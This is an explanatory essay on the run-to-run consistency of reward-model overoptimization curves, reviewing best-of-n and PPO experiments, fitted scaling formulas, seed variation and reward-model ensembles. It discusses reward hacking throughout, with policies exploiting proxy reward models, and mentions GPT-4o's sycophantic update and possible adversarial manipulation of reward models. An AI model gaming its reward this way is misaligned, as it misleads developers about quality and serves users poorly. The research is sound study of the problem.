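# Run-to-run consistency of reward-model overoptimization curves

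## Reward models, overoptimization and what would count as a consistent curve

Reward-model overoptimization is a decline in the quality of a language model's responses that occurs when developers optimize the model too strongly for a high score from a learned reward model. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use these estimates because training requires far more ratings than people could supply by hand. At first, quality rises with the score. With further optimization, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then drops. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

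In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing each to a different degree against the same reward model. Hired labelers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and at the heaviest levels the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labelers' choices. A plot of quality against the amount of optimization is called an overoptimization curve.

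The decline can also occur in a released product. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a set of lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), recounts how OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything a user told it. A reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other rewards, while the offline benchmarks looked fine. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what users want.

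Each curve comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of test prompts. Whether a second attempt would give the same curve depends on what the experimenter changes between attempts and how much of the curve has to match for the two to count as the same.

### Training a reward model on preference pairs

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses, one of which a labeler has marked as better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of two responses to prompt x, the formula sets the probability that a person picks A over B to

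P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, a lead of two gives 88, and a lead of three gives 95.

The network is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(winner over loser) across the data. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, but 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so misranked pairs have more influence on training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model for which labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, yielding 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those labelers agreed with one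 another about 73 percent of the time, so even a perfect fit to their choices would contain considerable disagreement.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt therefore doesn't change the fit, so the zero point is a convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, while other groups set zero at the average score of the model before optimization. Two curves that differ only in this convention can look different.

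### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model under optimization, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its score from the reward model is the proxy reward. Experimenters track how far the policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average, over responses y from the optimized policy, of log(optimized probability of y / starting probability of y)

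KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 6 nats, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 400 times as probable as it was under the initial policy.

Most overoptimization curves have d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change, and d grows in proportion to the change. Reward should also grow in proportion to the change, because nobody has yet optimized the starting policy for reward and so reward has no such minimum there. Reward plotted against d should therefore follow a straight line early in a run, and in Anthropic's experiments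 it roughly did.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n. Draw n responses from the starting policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Nothing in the model changes; the selection alone defines a new policy, and a larger n means more optimization. Its divergence follows from a short calculation, which *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) sets out. Rank every response the starting policy could give by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws falls at u with density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over those best draws, and because the average of log u over them is −1/n, the result is

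KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or d = 2.43. Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats, so progress along the axis is slow.

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence and can be far above the true value. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but a poor one for yes-or-no questions. Because the formula depends only on n, two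 best-of-n runs with the same n have the same horizontal position, and their curves can differ only in height.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), by contrast, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. Each round works roughly as follows. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then adjusts the weights to make better-than-expected responses more probable and the others less so. To discourage overly large steps, the objective introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) offers no further gain for moving the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one beyond a narrow interval around 1. The updated policy generates the next batch, and over many rounds the small steps add up to a large distance from the starting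 policy. Many developers also subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still presents a Bradley–Terry reward model plus a KL-penalized policy as the standard form of RLHF.

Experimenters produce PPO curves in two ways. Some score the policy at intervals during a single run. Others, including Stiennon and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues, train a separate policy for each point, with a different penalty strength each time. A smooth curve of the second kind is already some evidence that runs agree, because an unusual run would produce a point visibly off the curve.

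### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring the falling part of a curve with human judges is expensive because neighboring points differ little in quality. Each point therefore takes many judgments, and fitting a line takes many points. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for their training data alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labeling by using a large reward model in place of the labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response was always labeled as preferred. They used 100,000 such comparisons, a tenth of them held back for validation, to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to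 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models. Overoptimization in this setup is the stretch of the curve where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Measuring another point takes computing time but no labeler's time, so Gao and colleagues could collect enough points to fit a two-coefficient formula to each kind of curve.

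Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design at larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. They also ran a version with noisy labels, which were partly random, as human judgments are. About a third of these labels differed from the gold ranking.

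As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the setup does not capture the gap between the gold model and actual human intent. It probably also makes runs agree more closely than they would under human evaluation, because the gold model stays the same from run to run while panels of people differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that even in this synthetic setup, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes about 700 GPU-hours, and its PPO results are based on three seeds.

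### What can differ between two runs

A seed is the number that initializes a program's random choices. Seeds are only some of the places where two runs can come apart:

- The policy seed governs the PPO run: the order of the prompts and the responses that the policy happens to sample. To isolate it, an experimenter holds the reward model and the starting weights fixed. *WinDOM* (2026) reports such a test for a model that locates items on a computer screen. Three seeds from byte-identical starting weights ended within 0.9 percentage points of one another on one test and within 0.6 and 0.4 on two more. These are accuracies after successful training, and a policy deep in decline may well behave less tidily. Best-of-n has no training run, so the counterpart of a policy seed is the particular pool of responses drawn.
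- The reward model's fine-tuning seed sets the starting values of its new output layer and the order in which the comparisons arrive.
- The reward model's pretraining seed reaches further back, to the language model underneath. Changing it means pretraining again from scratch, which is costly. Eisenstein and colleagues did it five times at each of three model sizes and then fine-tuned each result five times, in order to study underspecification, where models equal on held-out data from the training distribution behave differently away from it.
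- The draw of preference data covers which prompts and response pairs went into the comparisons and how the labelers happened to choose. The Anthropic team split its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimized policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and later drifted apart, with the unoptimized model giving the lower one.
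- The evaluation prompts matter because a published curve is an average over many of them.
- The sizes of the policy and of the reward model are choices and not accidents. A curve that changes with size in an orderly way can still be perfectly repeatable at each size.

Averaging can hide large swings in reward on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues followed one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through best-of-n. As n grew from 1 to 30,000, the proxy reward of the selected answer rose from −0.19 to 0.95. The gold reward rose from −0.52 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 10, where the selected answer was a sponge. It fell to −0.34 at n = 100, for an answer about tornadoes, and recovered to 0.55 at n = 30,000, for one about potholes. This sequence does not show a rise-and-fall curve, which appears only when scores are averaged over many prompts. With too few prompts, two runs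 may disagree for reasons unrelated to training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training data for AI agents, compares three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs whose average scores differed by about two points, and attributes most of the spread on individual benchmarks to sampling noise in the evaluation.

The sources of variation are also nested, because policy seeds can vary while the reward model stays fixed. Runs that differ only in policy seed can all exploit the same reward-model errors, so agreement is easier to get among them than among runs that each have a newly trained reward model. A claim that curves are consistent therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of runs the experimenter compared.

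### Four senses of consistency

The weakest criterion for consistency is that both curves have the same shape, with the gold reward rising, peaking and then falling. Two curves would meet this criterion even if one peaked at 2 nats and the other at 200.

A stricter standard requires the same formula to fit both curves with the same coefficients, within measurement error. The coefficients can be compared only if both runs use the same zero point and scale for the gold reward.

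In practice, requiring runs to peak at the same location is stricter than requiring their coefficients to match. If the coefficients matched exactly, the peaks would too. But measured coefficients match only within some margin, and a curve is nearly flat around its top, so a small difference in the fit can move the peak a long way. The peak location also matters most to developers, because it marks where to stop optimizing.

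In the strongest sense, consistent runs also have similar exploiting outputs, the responses that earn a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Lambert's examples of what overoptimized models produce include long, confident, unhelpful answers and endless repetition of a rare word. One run could produce unhelpful answers and another could repeat a rare word, yet both could lose the same amount of gold reward at every d and so have identical curves. This similarity is also a matter of degree, because two runs might share a type of exploit without producing any of the same sentences.

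### Basins

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so each possible setting of them is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training is a path through that space. A basin is a connected region of the space from which training leads to similar behavior. An exploiting policy is one with a high proxy reward and a gold reward below the peak of its curve.

Repeatable curves, in any of the four senses, may not show that exploiting policies fill broad basins that training would reach from almost anywhere in parameter space. Runs may climb and decline in the same way because they share a starting point, a reward model or an averaging procedure. The horizontal axis also measures a change in outputs rather than a distance between weights, so two policies with very different weights can have a divergence of zero from each other.

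## The 2022 OpenAI study: two fitted formulas and how far they were tested

The case that overoptimization curves are regular starts with Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that the gold reward follows one short formula under best-of-n and a slightly different one under reinforcement learning. Each formula has two coefficients, which change smoothly as the reward model grows. In principle, repeatability is easy to test by rerunning the experiment and checking whether the coefficients match, but the team did little of this. They varied model sizes and the amount of data and said almost nothing about seeds, so most of their evidence on repeatability is indirect.

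### How the team set up the experiments

All the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned for two passes on human-written demonstrations from the InstructGPT project. The prompts, also from InstructGPT, covered a broad mix of written instructions. In the main experiment, each proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons, with the rest held back for validation. The team also ran one test with a 6-billion-parameter policy for comparison.

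Some of their choices made the curves tidier than they would be in practice. They used noise-free labels after finding that sampled labels gave noisier results. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, which puts all the curves on a common vertical axis. The PPO runs used mostly default settings and, outside one experiment, no KL penalty. They note that other settings might show other trends.

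### Two formulas and where they peak

Write R for the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, and d for the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b, which the paper writes as α and β, take different values for each method. In both formulas, a controls the rise and b the decline. For best-of-n, a is the initial slope of the curve. For reinforcement learning, log d is zero at d = 1, so a is the gold reward the formula gives at a divergence of one nat.

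The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, so Gao and colleagues tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the infinite slope, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing log d with a power of d adds a third coefficient. The best fits had small exponents, and a small power of d behaves much like a logarithm.

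To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at

d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b)

(A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula reduces to b, so the peak is at

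d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1)

The best-of-n curve falls back to zero gain at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at 2.7 times.

The exponential makes the location of the reinforcement-learning peak very sensitive to the coefficients. In a hypothetical case where a/b is 3, the peak is at d = exp(2), a divergence of about 55 nats. Raising a/b by 10 percent, to 3.3, moves the peak to about 99 nats. The same change in the best-of-n formula moves the peak from 2.25 nats to 2.72, or 21 percent. The reinforcement-learning peak becomes more sensitive as the ratio grows. Raising a/b from 4 to 4.4 moves it from about 403 nats to 898.

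A developer who uses one run's stopping point for another could stop at little more than half the second run's best divergence, or at nearly twice it, even when the runs' coefficients differ by only a tenth. By most standards, runs that close would count as a successful replication. The loss in gold reward would be small because the curve is so flat near its peak. A developer who stops at 55 nats when the true ratio of the coefficients is 3.3 still gets 96 percent of the peak reward, and one who stops at 99 nats when the true ratio is 3 gets 94 percent. The peak's location is therefore a poor statistic for judging whether two runs agree, and a safe stopping point estimated from one curve is less precise than the fit suggests.

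### The evidence for regularity

The best test in the study is a prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The later data could not have influenced their choice, which is rare in work of this kind. But the extrapolation is shorter than it sounds, because divergence grows so slowly with n that d increases by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16.

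The reinforcement-learning formula was never tested this way. Gao and colleagues state in the version they published at a machine learning conference in 2023 that they chose it after seeing all the data. They did fit the coefficients to the early part of each curve and check the fit against the rest. But they had rejected log(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated poorly, so the later parts of the curves had already influenced their choice of formula.

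The paper's other main evidence is how the coefficients change with the size of the reward model. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients follow roughly logarithmic trends in the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fits every reward model, and only b changes, falling as the reward model grows. The fitted curves therefore all have the same height at one nat, and those for larger reward models peak later and higher.

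The trend in the coefficients across proxy sizes is indirect evidence about variation between seeds. Each size is a separately trained network, so if randomness in training changed the coefficients a lot, the points would scatter around the trend, and they apparently don't scatter much. But the sizes span a factor of a thousand, and noise too small to notice over that range could still move a reinforcement-learning peak by tens of nats. The proxies also share a gold model and a set of comparisons, so their agreement doesn't show how much the coefficients would change with a new sample of preference data.

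To test the effect of policy size, the team optimized the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, although the team had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. As one possible explanation, they suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then model human writing better but be no better at exploiting the reward model.

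The peak is so sensitive to a/b that two reinforcement-learning runs must have close values of a/b for their peaks to nearly agree. If the peaks lie within 20 percent of each other in nats, the values differ by less than 0.1. The two runs also used different policy sizes, and in the forum post announcing the paper, leogao (Gao's username) called the evidence on policy size "very preliminary".

This regularity does not carry over from one optimization method to the other when optimization is measured by KL divergence. PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and far more to overoptimize. The team attributes this to best-of-n searching close to the starting policy, while each PPO step builds on the last, so that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, though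 PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reaches a higher peak in gold reward. The team also saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, a question-answering system, and later groups have repeated the experiment with open models.

### How the subset-average estimator smooths a curve

Best-of-n curves are smooth partly because of how Gao and colleagues computed the points. They used a method that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) derived in *WebGPT*, which needs fewer responses than running best-of-n repeatedly and averaging the gold reward of the selected responses. With repeated runs, each repetition at n = 1,000 uses 1,000 responses that don't help estimate the reward at any other n.

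Draw one pool of N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy reward, from position 1 for the lowest to position N for the highest. Now imagine every possible subset of n responses from the pool. In each subset, find the response with the highest proxy reward and note its gold reward, then average over all the subsets. Nobody has to list them. The response in position i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it, so its share of the wins is

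C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Multiply each gold reward by its share and add up. The result is unbiased, meaning that over many pools it averages out to the true best-of-n reward, and one pool serves for every n up to N.

An invented example with four responses shows what this does to a curve. Suppose their gold rewards, from lowest proxy reward to highest, are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3:

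| n | Shares of the four responses | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.30 |

Four responses to a single prompt are enough to produce a smooth curve that rises and then falls. Another four might produce an equally smooth curve that only rises. Neighboring points come from the same responses with slightly different weights, so sampling error bends the whole curve instead of scattering points around it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n, presents this reuse of samples as an advantage. Reuse is efficient, but it makes repeatability harder to judge, because a reader who takes smoothness as a sign of low noise will be too confident.

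The averaging also helps least at the right-hand end of the curve, where overoptimization happens. The top-ranked response always has a weight of n/N. When n is half the pool, that response has half the weight and the next one has about a quarter. When n equals N, the top-ranked response has all the weight, and only averaging over prompts keeps the curve steady. Without that averaging, a single prompt's scores can be erratic, as they are for the riddle about things full of holes.

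The estimator also cannot correct a faulty evaluator. Nakano and colleagues used it with a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of human judges. The estimates closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. The researchers expected the estimates to be too optimistic at large enough n, because selection would eventually overoptimize the second model as well.

### Where the regularity gives out

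The proxy reward, which is the quantity being optimized, was difficult to fit. Under best-of-n it looks linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit worked badly. When Gao and colleagues fitted the gold-reward formulas to it instead, the extrapolations were too low at high divergences for both methods. They also report occasional outliers with very small reward models and small datasets.

The team also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, because their accuracy was barely better than chance and they fell off the trend. This is defensible, since a reward model that barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones gives a policy little to optimize. But the smooth trends therefore describe only reward models that had learned the task, and the team chose the cutoff after seeing which models fit.

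More preference data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but a and b did not vary as cleanly with the amount of data as they did with reward-model size. The team gave no explicit law for data, and Aouad and colleagues set out to provide one in 2026.

Reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To see whether the small datasets gave too few training steps, the team compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686, four passes reached 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 reached 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward, but the extra data helped substantially. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold than small ones did. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI,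 so the team said it might be an artifact of their setup. Seeds probably matter more than usual near this threshold, since a small difference in training could decide whether a reward model learns anything, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

### Matching gold curves from different policies

The experiment on KL penalties comes closest to testing whether runs with the same curve produce the same policy. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths, holding the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped. Penalized runs stopped sooner along the curve than unpenalized ones, so the penalty worked like early stopping.

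At a given divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized ones. A reader of leogao's post inferred that the two kinds of training must produce different policies that happen to get the same gold score. The reply offered only a guess, that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same divergence and that those extra steps "do something weird". Another reader asked how far a penalized policy is from an early-stopped one when both are the same distance from the initial policy. That would be the measurement to have here, but the team did not have it to hand.

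This result is a problem for inferring similar policies from similar curves, because the gold rewards agree at every divergence even though the proxy rewards show that the policies differ. It is also the result the team was least confident in. In the replies, they said that the overlap had appeared in other environments but not with some other hyperparameters.

### Which results rest on repeated runs

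Gao and colleagues mention seeds once in the paper, in the caption of a figure that plots best-of-n gold reward at n = 1,000 against the reward model's validation loss (its error on held-out comparisons). According to the caption, most points are averages over multiple seeds. These are presumably reward-model seeds, since best-of-n involves no policy training. The figure tests whether reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of model size and training data, and Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that they do.

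The table sets out what stands behind each of the main results.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n gold reward at n = 1,000, by validation loss | Most points averaged over multiple seeds, with no spread stated |
| Best-of-n coefficients, by amount of data | Averaged across reward-model sizes |
| More passes over the data against more data | Averaged across reward-model sizes |
| Curves and coefficients, by reward-model size | One curve per size, no mention of seeds |
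| Effect of policy size | One run described per policy, repeated with a second reward model |
| Effect of the KL penalty | One curve per penalty strength, no mention of seeds |

The team could therefore have reported how much the best-of-n reward varies between reward-model seeds, at least at n = 1,000, but they published only the averages. Averaging across reward-model sizes can't isolate this variation, because it mixes the effect of size with any effect of the seeds. For reinforcement learning, they report no repeat runs with a new policy seed. The replies under the forum post don't mention seeds either.

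### Reading the coefficients through Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues also interpret a and b using a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise and that both are normally distributed. Picking responses with a high proxy reward then also picks responses with lucky noise, and the expected gold reward rises by only a fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

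Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a two-point gain in proxy reward brings a one-point gain in gold reward. Gold reward never falls in this model, however hard one selects, so this kind of noise can explain why gold reward lags behind proxy reward but not why it declines. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and the team interprets the difference between that line's slope and a as the amount of regressional failure.

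They attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the reward model saw in training, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this reading, b measures how badly the reward model fails outside the training range, and the fall in b with size shows that larger reward models are more robust. Causal failure means selecting for a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Length would be an example if informative answers merely tend to be long. The team expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data.

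The interpretation of a is less well supported than that of b, because it assumes that the proxy reward follows a straight line, and that fit failed. When a reader objected under leogao's post that the effects shouldn't separate so neatly, the reply defended the separation for a subset of regressional failure and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The 2023 version by Gao and colleagues keeps the regressional account but drops the detailed discussion of the other types. It also cautions that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in scale. Some of the fall in b may therefore come from large proxies becoming more like the gold model rather than from robustness that would hold up with a human judge.

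The formula also gives a prediction for developers who collect fresh preference data and retrain the reward model as they go. Split the total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the gold reward becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining adds b·d·log k, which offsets some of the decline and does not change the term that depends on a. The peak moves to k times its original distance. Gao and colleagues derive this by assuming that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay the same for each new reward model. The second assumption is run-to-run consistency in one of its stricter senses, and they present it as a simplification that needs further research.

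The curves do not cover adversarial failure, in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model. The team thought their models were too weak to do this. They considered it entirely plausible that later systems could, warned that the scaling laws may then break down, and advised caution in extrapolating from them. They added that such behavior might come with phase changes, which are abrupt shifts that interrupt a trend. The largest policy they tested had 6 billion parameters, and neither coefficient predicts where such a shift would occur.

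## Repeating the experiment with open models: five reward models and three policy runs

Gao and colleagues reported no repeat PPO runs with a new policy seed, and outsiders could not add any because the models were closed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from public models. They repeated the PPO runs with different policy seeds and, separately, retrained the reward model with different seeds. The policy seed made little difference to their curves, but the reward model's seed could determine whether the gold reward fell at all within the range they tested.

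### Rebuilding the experiment

The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a public family of language models. Coste and colleagues made reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from other Pythia models. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model in AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for methods that learn from human feedback. This gold model labeled a pair of the policy's responses to each of 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, the team mislabeled a quarter of the pairs to imitate the rate at which human labelers disagree.

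They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which is 8.4 nats or d = 2.90, close to OpenAI's 3.16. PPO ran for 3,000 steps, and most runs stayed below 150 nats. For PPO they estimated the divergence as the average of half the squared log probability ratio, because the plain average of the log ratio is noisy and can be negative. The two estimates agree only when the policies are close together. Runs within the study are comparable with one another, but a peak at 50 nats here may appear at a different value in another group's paper.

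In an appendix, the team repeated several of the 2022 curves. For best-of-n, they varied the reward model's size and the amount of data, averaging over five seeds. For PPO, they varied only the amount of data, averaging over three runs. The trends matched OpenAI's. The team calls the reproduction qualitative and did not refit the 2022 formulas, so it supports the consistency of the curves' shape but provides little evidence about the coefficients. For the best-of-n curves, they had to use the noisy labels because they found overoptimization difficult to observe by n = 12,500 with clean ones.

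### Three policy seeds

The main PPO figure shows the average and standard deviation across three policy seeds. Coste and colleagues used a single seed for their other PPO training curves "due to the low variance observed", and that low variance is evidence for run-to-run consistency.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the three-seed runs all had a KL penalty and their curves were relatively gentle. The team had chosen the penalty's strength for each method, usually 0.01, to give the best final gold reward. The team then used single seeds for runs with no penalty, assuming the variance would stay low even though those runs have steeper curves and go further into the region where a policy exploits the reward model most.

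The measurement does cover some decline, since with noisy labels, policies trained against a single reward model still overoptimized at a penalty of 0.01. Stopping the decline took a penalty twenty times as large. But the single-reward-model curve in that figure is also an average over five reward models, which smooths out some of the differences between policy seeds.

### Five reward models trained on the same data

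To build their ensembles, the team trained five reward models at a time with the same data and settings. Only the fine-tuning seed differed, so all five started from the same pretrained network.

For the 44-million-parameter models with clean labels, this was enough to change the curve. The five models had nearly the same validation loss, but under best-of-n some overoptimized and others did not. The model with the highest validation loss was among those that did not. A developer who chose the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have rejected that one and might have picked one that overoptimized.

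The five reward models are not consistent even by the weakest criterion, which is that all the curves rise and then fall. They may differ less than this suggests, because the curves end at 8.4 nats and one that hasn't fallen by then could still fall later. The models would then differ in where their curves peak. The right-hand end of each curve is also somewhat noisy, because each point there depends on little more than the top-ranked response to each of 1,000 prompts. A shallow dip in one curve could be due to chance in which responses were in the pool.

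The team calculated win rates by comparing the gold scores of each ensemble's responses with those of the five single-reward-model policies, prompt by prompt. The published conference version reports that with 44-million-parameter reward models, the win rate varied across the five policies with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points for best-of-n and 2.9 to 3.5 points for PPO. The PPO figures are averages over three policy seeds, so if differences between policy seeds caused all of that spread, individual runs would have to vary by √3 times as much, or 5 to 6 points. That is hard to reconcile with a variance low enough to ignore, so most of the spread probably comes from the reward models.

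Gao and colleagues had found only weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, and this result is consistent with that. But five models with almost the same loss are a poor test of whether loss predicts robustness, since a real relationship across a wide range of losses could easily fail to show up in such a narrow one. Accuracy might mislead even across a wide range, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a fixed training budget if it gives the policy's responses very similar scores, which slows reinforcement learning. That could matter for PPO, but it can't explain the best-of-n result, since best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

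### What an average of five curves hides

Coste and colleagues show the average of the five curves in the main figures and plot the curves separately in an appendix. Both 2022 formulas are linear in a and b, so if every curve follows R = d(a − b·d) with its own coefficients, the average follows the same formula exactly, with the average a and the average b. The same is true of the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning. A good fit to an averaged curve is therefore no evidence that the individual runs agree.

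In a hypothetical case, all five reward models have a = 1. Two of them have b = 0.25 and peak at d = 2. The other three have b = 0.15 and would peak at d = 3.33, beyond the end of the experiment.

| Curve | Peak location (d) | Gold reward at d = 2.90 | Fall from the peak by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, b = 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Three reward models, b = 0.15 | 3.33 | 1.64 | none yet |
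| Average of all five, b = 0.19 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 1% |

The average barely falls, even though gold reward has dropped by a fifth from its peak for two of the five reward models. The average also peaks at a distance where none of the individual curves does. A similar averaging effect may explain why the team found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels, even though some of their individual clean-label curves showed it.

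### Ensembles as a test of where the decline comes from

The study mainly aimed to reduce overoptimization by combining the five reward models into one score, but it works equally well as an experiment on variation between seeds. The other four reward models should reveal the errors a policy exploits if those errors are specific to one seed, whereas combining the models should change nothing if all five make the same errors.

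The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. The team also tried two conservative objectives. Rᵢ(x, y) is the score that reward model i gives response y to prompt x.

worst-case: R(x, y) = the minimum over i of Rᵢ(x, y)

uncertainty-weighted: R(x, y) = mean of Rᵢ(x, y) − λ · variance of Rᵢ(x, y)

The variance is calculated across the ensemble, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose four reward models give a response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2 and the variance is 4. A second response gets 2.5 from all five. The first response scores higher under averaging, because a single overestimate still raises the mean by a fifth of its size. The second scores higher under the worst-case objective, and also under the uncertainty-weighted one at λ = 0.5, which gives the first response 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. At λ = 0.1 the first response gets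 2.6 and again scores higher, so an overestimated response can still rank first when λ is small.

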